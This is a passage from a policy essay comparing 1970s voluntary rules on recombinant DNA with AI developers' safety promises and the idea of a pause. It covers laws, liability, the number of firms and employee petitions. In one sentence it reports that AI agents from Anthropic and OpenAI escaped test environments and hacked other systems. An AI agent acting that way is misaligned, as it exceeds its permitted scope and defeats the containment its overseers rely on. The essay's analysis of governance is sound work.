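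In the model, precautions always slow a developer down and never improve its product. Drug companies' experience suggests otherwise, since many of the measures that kept engineered bacteria in the tank also kept other microbes out of the drug. If AI safety work also improves the product, restraint may put developers at less of a disadvantage than they fear.

Protecting model weights is the closest parallel. Weights are expensive to train and can be stolen, so a developer would want good security even if it cared nothing about public safety. But self-interest alone would not lead it to pay for security strong enough to keep out a foreign government, because the extra security costs far more and mainly protects other people.

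Programs that block help with biological weapons might save a company from a scandal, but they mostly protect people who aren't its customers. An ordinary customer gets nothing from them and may find that the model refuses a harmless question.

Customers might still come to demand safer models. Nick Reese, a former technology official at the Department of Homeland Security, told the Associated Press that AI companies could measure success as airlines do, by running on time and not crashing. But he also said that "we do tolerate significant AI failures," whereas nobody tolerates airline crashes. As long as that is true, a developer will lose fewer customers by releasing an unreliable model than an airline would by flying an unsafe plane.

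A reputation for safety can also be worth money. The critics who called Anthropic unsafe in November 2026 accused it of using that reputation to attract investors and staff, which makes sense only if investors and staff value it. This gives a company a reason to take visible precautions, but a weaker reason to take precautions nobody would notice or to keep a promise after it has sold its shares.

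None of these benefits makes up for a long delay, and here AI restraint probably does cost more than restraint in biotechnology did. Han and colleagues point out that a vaccine developer cannot collect its prize until it has shown the authorities that the vaccine is safe, while the winner of an AI race can usually release its model right away. Lilly was in the vaccine developer's position and could not have sold insulin in 1979 however large its tanks were, so waiting a few months for NIH did not mean losing a few months of sales. An AI company that holds back a finished model starts losing sales immediately.

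## The laws, lawsuits and funding behind the voluntary rules

A company may accept a burdensome rule because it thinks the rule is sensible, or because it fears something worse if it refuses. Biotechnology companies had reason to fear that Congress might make the NIH Guidelines compulsory, that a court might use the Guidelines as the standard for judging an accident, and that the universities they worked with could lose federal money for breaking them. More law applies to AI developers in December 2026 than ever applied to those companies, but much of it has little to do with whether developers keep their safety promises.

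### The bills in Congress

On 2 June 1976, three weeks before NIH issued the Guidelines, its director met about 30 industry representatives. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, they seemed hesitant to commit their companies to following the rules, mainly because they worried about trade secrets.

The government looked for ways to compel compliance. In March 1977 a committee of federal agencies concluded that existing law did not clearly cover all recombinant DNA research and recommended a new statute. Two environmental groups had already asked the health department to regulate the work under its powers against communicable disease, but the department declined.

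The bill that most alarmed scientists was Senator Edward Kennedy's S. 1217. *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, a hostile account in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, describes the bill as creating a federal commission that would license and inspect laboratories and fine scientists up to $10,000 a day for each violation. Fields reported in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* that six of the commission's eleven members would come from outside biology.

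Fields adds that many researchers had wanted a federal law that spring because it would set uniform rules for universities and industry. Harvard also wanted the law to override local rules. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reports that the university withdrew its support for the House bill when an amendment weakened the language on federal standards. A committee chairman then asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a replacement.

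S. 1217 and the final House version, H.R. 11192, got through committee but never reached a floor vote. According to the Office, this was because the RAC had gained new members and a larger role, scientists increasingly thought the hazard was small, and they lobbied hard against the stricter provisions. Sullivan noted in *Legislative the Laboratories*, a press report from the time, that the lobbyists included some of the people who had first raised the alarm. In June 1978 Kennedy and five other senators wrote to the health secretary, conceding that a law was unlikely and asking him to use his existing powers to fix the gaps.

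This makes it harder to credit Congress with Eli Lilly's compliance, since a company that feared only Congress would have had less reason to comply by June 1979, when Lilly first asked to exceed the 10-litre limit. The senators had mostly given up a year earlier. Compulsory rules were still possible, because the RAC had just voted in favour of them, but the next major bill, Senator Stevenson's reporting requirement (S. 2234), was much milder. He introduced it on 29 January 1980, the day NIH published the voluntary procedure for companies. Even this bill drew complaints, because it covered planned experiments and scientists cannot easily predict where their research will lead.

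### Cambridge and Berkeley

Local governments acted faster. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, Mayor Alfred Vellucci wanted to stop the research at Harvard and warned that something like Frankenstein's monster might crawl out of a laboratory. Time's *Doomsday* reports that Harvard and MIT agreed to suspend P3 work while a board of eight citizens studied the question. In February 1977 the city council overrode Vellucci and let the work resume under rules slightly stricter than NIH's.

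The universities in Cambridge had to follow the Guidelines anyway. Berkeley's ordinance mattered more to industry because it required private laboratories to follow the Guidelines too, and Cetus, one of the first biotechnology companies, had its headquarters there. Cetus's compliance was therefore not voluntary. But the Office mentions no such ordinance in Indianapolis or South San Francisco, where Lilly and Genentech were. Those companies had only the example of Cambridge to show them that an angry city could halt research.

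This pressure also faded. By 1981 states and towns were making little effort to pass new rules. Maryland, which had one of the two most comprehensive state laws, repealed it in 1982, according to a footnote in McGarity and Bayer's *Federal Regulation of Emerging Genetic Technologies* (1983).

### The fear of being sued

Roger Dworkin, a law professor, asked Paul Berg to let him speak at the Asilomar conference. On the last night he told the scientists what might happen to them and their institutions if their research hurt anyone. Grace reports that the talk frightened them and encouraged them to produce recommendations the next day.

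Companies had the same reason to worry. A person who fell ill from an engineered microbe could sue for negligence, and would have to show that the company had been careless and that this had caused the illness. The Office of Technology Assessment expected a court to look first to the Guidelines to decide what a careful company would have done. If the company had broken them, the court would almost certainly find it negligent, provided the victim could prove the rest of the case. Breaking the Guidelines could therefore cost a company a great deal of money, even though NIH could not fine it.

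Following the rules would not guarantee safety from a lawsuit, because courts had sometimes found a whole profession's normal practice too lax. In 1974, for instance, a court held that eye doctors could be negligent for not testing patients under 40 for glaucoma, even though few doctors tested them.

The victim would usually find it hardest to prove where the microbe came from. An engineered organism might be unusual enough to be traced to the only company working with it, but an ordinary-looking one might be impossible to trace. The Office thought a recent California ruling could help if several companies used the same organism. The ruling let women whose mothers had taken a drug that allegedly caused cancer sue its manufacturers without knowing which one had made the pills, and the manufacturers would split any damages by market share.

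Lawsuits are a poor deterrent to some kinds of harm. A company might ignore the risk of making many people slightly ill, because few of them would sue. Damages also cannot compensate the victims of a catastrophe that bankrupts the company. Fear of liability therefore gave companies more reason to prevent an infection in one worker than to prevent an epidemic, the fear that had started the debate over recombinant DNA.

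The Office was also predicting what a court would do, since no such case had come up. We have a vivid account of liability frightening scientists at Asilomar, but much less evidence of how far it influenced companies' decisions.

### NIH's money

Maxine Singer told a scientific forum in March 1977 that the threat to withdraw research support was "a powerful sanction." As evidence, she pointed to scientists who had made material under the Asilomar recommendations and destroyed it after the new Guidelines prohibited it. Her talk appears in the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977).

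McGarity and Bayer found that NIH had used this sanction only once by 1983, presumably against Martin Cline for his unauthorised treatment of patients. Perhaps the threat deterred everyone else. But NIH also did little to look for violations, so it may have had few chances to punish anyone.

NIH funding also gave the agency some influence over companies, because a university that received it had to follow the Guidelines in its privately funded projects too. Lilly's support for the insulin group at the University of California, San Francisco, did not exempt the group, although Lilly did move Axel Ullrich's work to France. A company with its own laboratories and scientists had little reason to worry about losing NIH grants.

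Singer said enforceable rules were urgently needed for work without federal funding, but she thought NIH was the wrong body to enforce them because it was also the field's main sponsor.

### Companies that arrived later

By 1981, the bills had failed and the towns had lost interest. That was the context for the Office's warning that newcomers, who had never felt those pressures, might take shortcuts.

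Later events only partly support this. The National Academies' *Governmental Regulation of Biotechnology*, looking back about ten years after Asilomar, reports that several companies had recently bypassed the RAC and taken their proposals directly to the federal agencies that regulated their products. These companies no longer felt obliged to consult a committee with no power over them, but they still faced oversight, because the agencies could refuse permission.

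Asking NIH for approval had also become risky for companies, because someone else's lawsuit against NIH could delay them. In September 1983 the Foundation on Economic Trends, a public interest group, sued NIH for approving outdoor tests of engineered organisms without a full environmental review. A judge blocked one test and barred NIH from approving any more. In 1985 an appeals court ruled that a shorter review would be enough.

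By then, some in industry had come to want regulation. Richard Mahoney of Monsanto argued that companies should help write the rules because rules would come regardless. He also opposed regulatory delays that might make the United States lose its lead.

### Washington's powers over AI

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House) on 2 June 2026. It opens by praising the AI industry and rejecting "overly burdensome regulation." Its main provisions, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, require officials to develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks and to decide which models are capable enough to need attention. Officials must also design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government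 up to 30 days' access to such a model before releasing it to selected partners. *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (PPC Land, 2026) points out that Trump had revoked a similar but mandatory scheme in January 2025.

The order expressly creates no licensing requirement, but ten days later the administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to people abroad and to foreigners inside the country. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the result a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable. Anthropic restored both models on 1 July.

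Next, OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company's objection that such a process should not become "the long-term default."

Critics with quite different politics called this licensing under another name, including the progressive Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), and the Foundation for American Innovation, which generally favours faster technological progress, in *What Should Be Done* (2026). Just Security, a legal journal, argues that courts would quickly block compulsory licensing unless a statute allowed it. That may be right, but both companies had complied within weeks, and NIH never had that kind of power over Lilly.

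### States, Europe and the new Congress

California's power to fine large developers for violating their own frameworks is the clearest case of legal backing for a voluntary promise. The federal government has been trying to weaken such laws. In December 2025 Trump signed an order aimed at pre-empting or penalising burdensome state regulation of AI, though the law firm DWT (2025) thought states were certain to challenge any concrete steps. Jenner & Block, another law firm, expected California and Colorado to be the main targets (*Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*). Harvard had also wanted the federal government to override local rules on recombinant DNA, but as part of a law that would have set national safety standards.

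The European Union has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's report *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. PPC Land reported that Anthropic had agreed by 1 June to give the Commission access to its Mythos model. The approaching deadline may have encouraged Anthropic to agree, much as the threat of a law may have encouraged biotechnology companies to comply voluntarily.

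Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers this kind of testing. If they are right, the Commission can act against a model on the market but not against much of the development work that a pause would stop.

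American lawsuits mostly concern other harms. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida did so in June. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) describes their claim that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice, among other things. The suits give OpenAI a reason to be careful about what it tells customers, but they do little to enforce a promise about biological weapons or halting development.

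A court could one day treat safety frameworks as a measure of reasonable care, as it would probably have treated the Guidelines. But if a developer wrote itself a strict framework, a victim might more easily show that the developer had fallen short of it. The developer's lawyers would then have a reason to prefer vague wording, which is already common.

Congress may soon matter more, because Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and take control in January. The news site Transformer judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. Developers' position now resembles that of biotechnology companies in 1977, when a law seemed likely and good behaviour might help prevent or soften it.

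### More law, but less predictable

On paper, AI developers' promises have more law behind them than the biotechnology rules did. No federal statute required Lilly to follow the Guidelines, and the agencies that could regulate its insulin had little power over a process whose dangers were only hypothetical. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, for example, had to show a significant risk to workers before it could set a standard. In 2026 the American government forced a leading AI developer to withdraw its models without waiting for proof that they had caused harm.

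But a threat makes a company keep its promises only if keeping them helps it avoid the threat. Lilly knew what NIH wanted, because NIH had published the rules. AI developers have had much less guidance. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes a series of interventions in individual companies without clear rules. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the approval system "almost vibes-based" in remarks that PYMNTS quotes.

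Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* raises a more serious suspicion, that the administration was not very frightened of Anthropic's model and was continuing a feud that began when the company insisted on limits to military use. The government did cite security concerns. If the suspicion is correct, though, Anthropic suffered partly because it had kept to its own restrictions, and other developers might conclude that such restrictions are dangerous.

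California's and the EU's laws support voluntary commitments better, because a developer can read the laws and work out how to comply. They would still depend on someone discovering a breach. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research organisation, says companies' voluntary reports have proved insufficient, and wants a legal duty to report serious incidents and the power to investigate them.

### Could anything replace NIH's money?

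AI developers get their money from investors and customers, so no public body can discipline them by withdrawing a research grant. Government contracts are the nearest equivalent, but the Pentagon has used them to press a developer to loosen its restrictions. Al Habtoor Research Centre recounts that Anthropic refused to let the military use its models without restriction for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by naming the company a supply chain risk, which effectively barred defence contractors from using its technology. Anthropic was still challenging the designation in two federal courts in April 2026.

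Controlling access to chips would give a government more leverage, because nobody can train a frontier model without a great many of them. It could let companies buy advanced chips only if they followed a published safety standard. But a developer keeps the chips it has already bought, while a scientist has to reapply when a grant runs out. The condition would therefore affect the developer's next data centre much more than its current one.

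Cloud computing is more like a grant in this respect, because the provider can cut off a customer at any time. Cutting off access would work best against developers that rent their computers. Google owns its data centres, so it would have to police itself. Microsoft and Amazon also develop models, so they would be deciding whether to cut off their own rivals. An independent body would have to make that decision instead, and it would probably need a new law to force the providers to carry it out.

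NIH needed no new law because it could attach conditions to its grants. The US government could do the same with its AI contracts by buying only from developers that follow a common safety standard. But a developer with enough private customers could turn the contracts down, while few university biologists in the 1970s could have managed without NIH funding.

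## The number of firms and the role of scientists

When nobody can compel companies to follow a rule, compliance depends heavily on how many companies there are and whether the people doing the work want to comply. AI looks better placed on the first count, because about ten developers train the most capable models, whereas more than 200 American companies were working in biotechnology by 1983. But most of the evidence of good behaviour in biotechnology comes from earlier years, when the field was much smaller. The biologists who called for the 1974 deferral ran their own laboratories and could stop the work themselves, while most leading AI researchers work for the companies that would have to pause.

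### From a dozen companies to more than 200

In April 1977 the drug industry's trade association told a House subcommittee that three of its 129 member companies were doing recombinant DNA research and three more were supporting it at universities. That July, Rebecca Rawls of *Chemical & Engineering News* looked beyond the drug industry and estimated that "fewer than a dozen" companies were supporting such research or had definite plans to. Her article is attached to *Letter from G. Willard Fornell to Norman J. Latker* (1977). Upjohn had been learning the techniques for about a year, and Abbott Laboratories planned to start later that month. Every company Rawls contacted said it was following the NIH Guidelines. These were only assurances, but the field was small enough for one reporter to contact much of it.

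Growth came a few years later. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Commercial Biotechnology* (1984) lists the American companies in the field and gives founding dates for most of the new ones, which allows a rough count for 1980.

| Date | Companies | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| July 1977 | Fewer than 12 | Companies doing, funding or definitely planning recombinant DNA research |
| End of 1980 | About 40 | New biotechnology firms only |
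| End of 1981 | Over 80 | New biotechnology firms only |
| 1983 | 219 | New firms and established companies |

The later figures are too high for recombinant DNA alone, because the Office also counted firms that used other new techniques, such as fusing cells to make antibodies. The figure for 1980 leaves out established companies such as Eli Lilly, and any new firm that had closed by the time the Office made its list.

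Even so, the Office called its list "a very conservative estimate" of the whole field. It included a company only if two sources confirmed its activities. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Firms in the United States Commercializing Biotechnology*, an appendix, explains that this rule excluded more than ten new firms that kept out of public view. About ten other companies were missing because they considered their biotechnology work secret or would not say whether they did any. By then, nobody could have checked whether the whole industry was following a voluntary rule, because there was no complete list of the companies in it.

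Lilly first asked to exceed the 10-litre limit in 1979, and the Office published its finding of no known industrial violations in April 1981. Most of the compliance record therefore dates from when there were between a dozen and several dozen companies. By 1983 NIH had relaxed the rules considerably, so we don't know whether 200 companies would have kept to the strict ones.

### How many frontier developers there are

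Five American companies train models at or near the frontier: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia also develop models. In China the main competitors are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, and Europe has Mistral. That makes about five companies on a strict count and about a dozen on a looser one. Twenty companies signed the Seoul commitments, but several of them are far behind the leaders. On any of these counts, the number of frontier AI companies today is closer to the number of biotechnology companies in 1977 than in 1983.

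The Chinese companies should be counted separately because most of the pressures on American developers barely affect them. A California fine, a hostile Congress or a petition by American employees gives DeepSeek little reason to hold back. An agreement among the five American companies would be much easier to reach than one that included the Chinese companies, but it would do less to reassure a developer that fears being overtaken.

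Open-weight models raise another difficulty. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Mistral have all published the weights of major models. Publishing weights greatly weakens a promise to keep safeguards in place, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot undo the release. Such releases have little effect on a pause in training new frontier models, which only a few companies can do.

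### The chance that everyone keeps a promise

The number of companies matters because each additional company is another that could break its promise. Suppose each has a 95 per cent chance of keeping its promise, whatever the others do. The chance that two companies both keep it is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 per cent, and the chance that *n* companies all keep it is 0.95ⁿ.

| Number of companies | Chance that all of them keep the promise |
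|---|---|
| 5 | 77 per cent |
| 10 | 60 per cent |
| 50 | 8 per cent |
| 219 | About 1 in 76,000 |

For 50 companies to do as well as five, each would need to be about 99.5 per cent reliable.

However, real companies don't decide independently, because they face many of the same pressures and so tend to keep or break their promises together. Suppose there is a 95 per cent chance of calm conditions, in which every company complies, and a 5 per cent chance of a crisis, in which none does. Each company is still 95 per cent reliable, but the chance that all of them comply is now also 95 per cent, whether there are five companies or 50. The drawback is that any failure involves every company.

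One company's breach can also cause others. Several AI safety frameworks let a developer take account of what its competitors do. If any breach releases every company from its promise, an agreement among five companies has a 23 per cent chance of collapsing completely. If the promises were unconditional, a single breach would leave four companies still complying.

The size of the group also affects how reliable its members are. Five companies can watch one another fairly closely, and a company that cheats is likely to be named. Such monitoring was harder in biotechnology by 1983, although business ties helped a little. Established companies often hired new firms to do their genetic engineering, as when Norden Laboratories paid Cetus to develop a vaccine against a disease of newborn pigs. A small firm known for carelessness might have lost such customers.

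An AI pause needs fewer companies to comply than the recombinant DNA guidelines did, but it is less able to survive a breach by one of them. A biotechnology company that ignored the 10-litre limit might have got one hormone to market sooner, but companies working on other products would have lost nothing and had no reason to ignore it too. General-purpose AI models compete with one another in almost every use, so a developer that kept training while the others paused could take customers from all of them and give them a reason to resume.

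For safety, as distinct from competition, biologists also needed nearly everyone to comply. If an engineered microbe had been able to start an epidemic, one careless laboratory would have been enough to cause one, however well the others behaved. Biologists were fortunate that the danger turned out to be small.

### The cost of joining the race

Gene splicing needed little equipment and few people. Rawls reported that General Electric's gene-splicing project employed three professionals. George Pieczenik, a biologist at Rutgers, told Congress that year that the technology was trivial and that an undergraduate could cut up the DNA, though working out what the experiment had produced was harder. Berg recalled that few companies employed anyone with the skill at first, but universities were training more people all the time.

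The Office of Technology Assessment credited venture capital with enabling small companies to build on university research. Large drug, chemical and energy companies also invested in them or gave them contracts. Time's *Shaping Life In the Lab* describes DNA companies "proliferating from coast to coast," although James Watson told the magazine, "I wouldn't buy gene-splicing stock for my grandmother." By March 1983 Genentech employed 75 scientists with doctorates, but several firms on the Office's list had only three.

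Training a frontier AI model costs far more than recombinant DNA work did. Cetus raised $115 million in 1981, then a Wall Street record for an initial public offering. Private investment in commercial biotechnology across the United States passed $1 billion in 1983. Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 raised more than $81 billion, roughly 20 times the 1983 US total after adjusting for inflation.

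The difficulty of entering the field is probably AI's clearest advantage over recombinant DNA for a voluntary pause. If the dozen companies working on recombinant DNA in 1977 had agreed to stop, more than 80 new firms could have entered the field by the end of 1981 without having promised anything. A pause agreed by today's frontier developers would face fewer newcomers, because hardly anyone else could afford to develop frontier models.

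That protection would weaken over time. Better chips and methods keep lowering the cost of training a model of any given ability, so companies that are now well behind could reach today's frontier during a long pause. The small number of developers is therefore a better argument for a pause of a few months than for one of several years.

### Scientists who stopped their own work

The historian Sheldon Krimsky wrote that the list of signatories to the 1974 letter "reads like a Who's Who in molecular biology" (quoted in Grace). Watson already had a Nobel Prize, and Berg and Baltimore later won theirs. Younger scientists could not easily dismiss the warning as coming from outsiders or people who did not understand the experiments.

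The signatories would also have to give something up, because the two kinds of experiment that their letter asked everyone to defer were close to what Berg, Cohen and Boyer were already doing.

Scientists had ways to press their colleagues to comply with the letter's request. Fredrickson describes a largely self-regulating profession in which most basic research depended on public money and other scientists judged each grant proposal. Anyone who ignored the letter would eventually need the approval of people who had complied with it. NIH could also withdraw funds.

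University science was also unusually open, and the first warning depended on that openness. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Berg's laboratory, attended a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor and discussed the planned virus experiment with other students and her instructor. Robert Pollack heard about the experiment this way and telephoned Berg. Pollack later complained that nobody should be allowed to do the first and messiest experiments in secret and then announce the result at a press conference. An AI company employee who described an unreleased project so freely would probably break a confidentiality agreement.

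Scientists continued to bear the delay themselves after the Guidelines took effect. In a 1977 talk printed by the House Committee on Science and Technology, Maxine Singer said the requirements had slowed research. Scientists could not do some permitted experiments because they lacked a suitable laboratory or an approved host organism. Singer thought the slower pace was useful because it gave people time to study the results, but admitted it was frustrating in work that depends on acting quickly on an exciting idea.

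According to Singer, some colleagues had correctly warned that raising the alarm would set off an irrational public reaction that nobody could contain. By the time of Singer's talk, scientists were dealing with hearings, hostile bills and local campaigns. AI researchers have a similar reason to hesitate before speaking out, since they can't control what politicians will do with a warning.

### Changed minds and new companies

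Opinion among biologists shifted quickly. Joshua Lederberg, another Nobel laureate, was in a small minority when he voted with Watson and Cohen against the final statement at Asilomar. In June 1977, 137 of the 160 scientists at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, the annual meeting that had started the controversy in 1973, signed an open letter to Congress. They warned that new laws could badly hold back research and said that four years of experience had shown no sign of actual hazard. Rawls reported this in the article attached to Fornell's letter.

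In April 1981 David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter calling for the original halt and helped to organise Asilomar, proposed with Allan Campbell that the Guidelines become a voluntary code, with lower containment for most experiments and no punishment for ignoring it. This would have put universities in roughly the same position as companies. Johnson records that a working group rejected making the rules voluntary. In February 1982 the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept them binding on institutions with NIH funding. Most of the committee was therefore more cautious than Baltimore by then.

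By the early 1980s at least four of the eleven signatories had ties to biotechnology companies. Boyer had co-founded Genentech, Cohen had advised Cetus, Berg had helped found DNAX, and Baltimore was advising Collaborative Research. The only commercial interest known to have overlapped with the deferral was the patent application by Cohen and Boyer's universities.

There is little evidence that money changed the scientists' minds. Watson turned against the rules early and disparaged the industry's shares. The 137 scientists at the Gordon Conference signed their letter when hardly any biotechnology companies existed to employ or pay them. New evidence about the hazard explains the shift better. Commercial ties would have mattered more if that evidence had pointed to more danger rather than less, because Berg and Boyer would then have been asking companies they had founded to stop work.

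AI researchers reached that position much earlier. Most of the people who best understand frontier models already work for the developers, and many own shares in these companies. Their warnings are well informed, but they could lose a great deal by acting on them.

### What AI researchers have asked for

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the resulting systems. They added that society might need "the option to buy time," but that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated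 AI development.

The people named are as eminent in AI as those named in 1974 were in biology. They include Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. AI therefore now has the eminent support that Grace found missing in 2015.

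The AI employees' request was much weaker than the one in 1974. Berg and his colleagues announced that they were deferring experiments and asked others to join them. The AI employees asked a government to help build tools that might one day make a slowdown possible, and promised nothing about their own work. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, came closest to the 1974 approach when he called, in a personal comment, for the companies to start designing these tools voluntarily, before the government became involved.

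Some of the signatories have far more power to stop research than Berg ever had. Amodei runs a company that trains frontier models, whereas Berg could halt only the work in his own laboratory and had to persuade everyone else. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, gave the usual reason such people ask for coordination: "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally." That position is consistent, but signing requires very little sacrifice, so the statement is better evidence that the signatories are worried than that they would accept a loss.

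The executives' signatures also make it hard to tell how much pressure comes from employees. They probably made it safer for junior staff to sign, and an Anthropic employee who signed alongside the chief executive was not defying the company. A petition that management opposed would be better evidence of what employees are willing to risk.

Senior researchers also disagree about how dangerous AI is. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks, and Bengio has also warned of catastrophe, but LeCun spent years dismissing such fears as exaggerated. Some biologists also dissented in 1974, and the deferral still held, but they had less to gain from breaking it than an AI company would have from breaking a pause.

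### Whether employees can make a company stop

Employees of AI companies can put pressure on their employer when enough of them act together. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract expire. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned, and Altman returned within days.

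Neither case is a close match for a pause. Google gave up one contract that mattered little to its main business. OpenAI's employees got their chief executive reinstated by threatening to leave, and many of them stood to profit from a share sale that his dismissal had put at risk. The episode shows that a developer can hardly function if most of its staff threaten to leave, but it gives no reason to think they would make the same threat to stop their own work and reduce the value of their shares.

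Individual resignations have had less effect. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems smarter than people, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had taken a back seat to products. He then joined Anthropic, and OpenAI went on developing more powerful models. Chief executives called for a slowdown after the Anthropic researcher's resignation in 2026, but mostly on condition that others slowed down too.

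A resignation can make an AI company less careful, since the people most likely to leave over safety are those who were arguing for it inside. If they join a rival, their skills help the rival to compete. A biologist who gave up an experiment in 1974, by contrast, could work on something else while keeping the same job, laboratory and colleagues.

Employees who leave may also find it hard to explain why publicly. In May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice afterwards. A tenured professor had much less to fear from criticising a university's safety record, though a graduate student might have been more nervous.

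AI employees acting together probably have more power over their own company than academic biologists had over their universities, but less power over the field. In 1974, the scientist who ran a laboratory could decide alone to stop its work, and the people who signed the letter could put pressure on colleagues almost everywhere through grants, meetings and reputation. Stopping a frontier developer would take either its executives or a large part of its staff, and the other developers could carry on, so employees would need to organise across several companies at once. The July statement suggests that they can, at least when they are only making a request.

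The employees' power may not last. Their threat to leave works because developers need skilled researchers, and the signatories think AI could soon do much of the research. If the signatories are right, employees who want to be able to insist on a pause would do better to settle its terms while the companies still depend on them.

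## How the hazard was reassessed and the rules relaxed

When NIH issued the Guidelines in June 1976, scientists had tested hardly any of the dangers they were meant to prevent. Within six years most biologists were convinced that the usual laboratory bacterium, *E. coli* K-12, could not start an epidemic, and NIH had lifted most of the restrictions on using it. The rules that companies followed voluntarily therefore became easier to follow almost every year. AI developers have so far faced the opposite trend, because tests since 2023 have mostly found newer models more capable of doing damage.

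### Five revisions

Fredrickson writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that within six months the rules clearly needed revision. The molecular biologists who wrote them had not consulted enough experts on infection, who knew better how unlikely K-12 was to cause an epidemic. NIH had also promised frequent revisions without setting a procedure for making them. In the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, Walters suspects that this omission caused more trouble than the strictness of the rules, because a proposal to change the rules could look like a proposal to break them.

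The RAC started revising the Guidelines in January 1977 and took almost two years to finish. NIH held a public hearing in December 1977, and the health department held another in September 1978 and received 170 letters. The new Guidelines took effect on 2 January 1979. They added a procedure for amending the rules, which the earlier version had lacked, and further changes followed quickly. NIH had to publish a proposed change at least 30 days before a RAC meeting, the committee discussed it in public, and the director decided.

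| Date of issue | Main changes |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | Many experiments exempt; lower containment for others; a procedure for further changes |
| January 1980 | Lower containment for some work with K-12; most scientists using it notify only their local biosafety committee |
| November 1980 | Lower containment for work with other host organisms; less reporting to NIH |
| July 1981 | Work with K-12 and a few other hosts exempt |
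| April 1982 | Rules still binding on institutions with NIH funding; advance review only for certain experiments |

By April 1981, when the Office of Technology Assessment published its study, about 85 per cent of permitted experiments needed only the lowest level of containment, and about 97 per cent no longer needed federal registration or review. K-12 was the host in roughly 80 per cent of the experiments under the Guidelines, so exempting it that July released most of the field from them. Johnson records that the RAC voted for the exemption after representatives of the local biosafety committees, which had to apply the rules, wrote to ask for a change. The committees had evidently concluded that most of this work was unnecessary.

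The RAC came close to abandoning binding rules. In December 1981 it published a plan, based on David Baltimore's proposals, to make the Guidelines voluntary and replace the remaining bans with warnings against cloning toxin genes and spreading drug resistance. Three days later NIH published an alternative from Susan Gottesman, who had chaired the working group on the revision. Her version kept the Guidelines binding, and in February 1982 the RAC chose it over its own draft by 17 votes to 3.

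Work with E. coli K-12 was already exempt, so the vote did not show that the committee still thought most of the research was dangerous. Walters says that Fredrickson and the RAC's chair, the former congressman Ray Thornton, had wanted to keep the committee partly because it reassured the public and politicians. A binding rule that restricts very little is easy to keep, and it would have been much harder to bring back if some new host organism had turned out to be dangerous.

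Walters estimates that Asilomar and the RAC together delayed the research by two or three years at most. By early 1979 Maxine Singer, one of the people who had first urged caution, was complaining that NIH was relaxing the rules too slowly.

### Whether K-12 could start an epidemic

In June 1977, 45 experts in infectious disease and microbiology met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, to consider whether K-12 could become dangerous. The Office of Technology Assessment summarises their conclusions:

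- K-12 does not flourish in the human gut.
- Nobody had shown that the plasmids permitted by the Guidelines could spread from K-12 to other *E. coli* there.
- K-12 did not become harmful even when scientists used standard genetic techniques to give it genes known to help other bacteria cause disease.

The third point was especially reassuring because researchers had deliberately tried to make the strain dangerous and failed. If it stayed harmless even with genes chosen for their role in disease, a random piece of foreign DNA was unlikely to make it dangerous.

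The Office explains that an engineered bacterium can harm the public only through a chain of events. Someone has to put a hazardous gene into it, and the bacterium then has to escape, multiply, establish itself somewhere, and produce whatever causes the disease. The chance of the whole chain is the product of the chances of each step, given the steps before it, so it can't be greater than the smallest of them.

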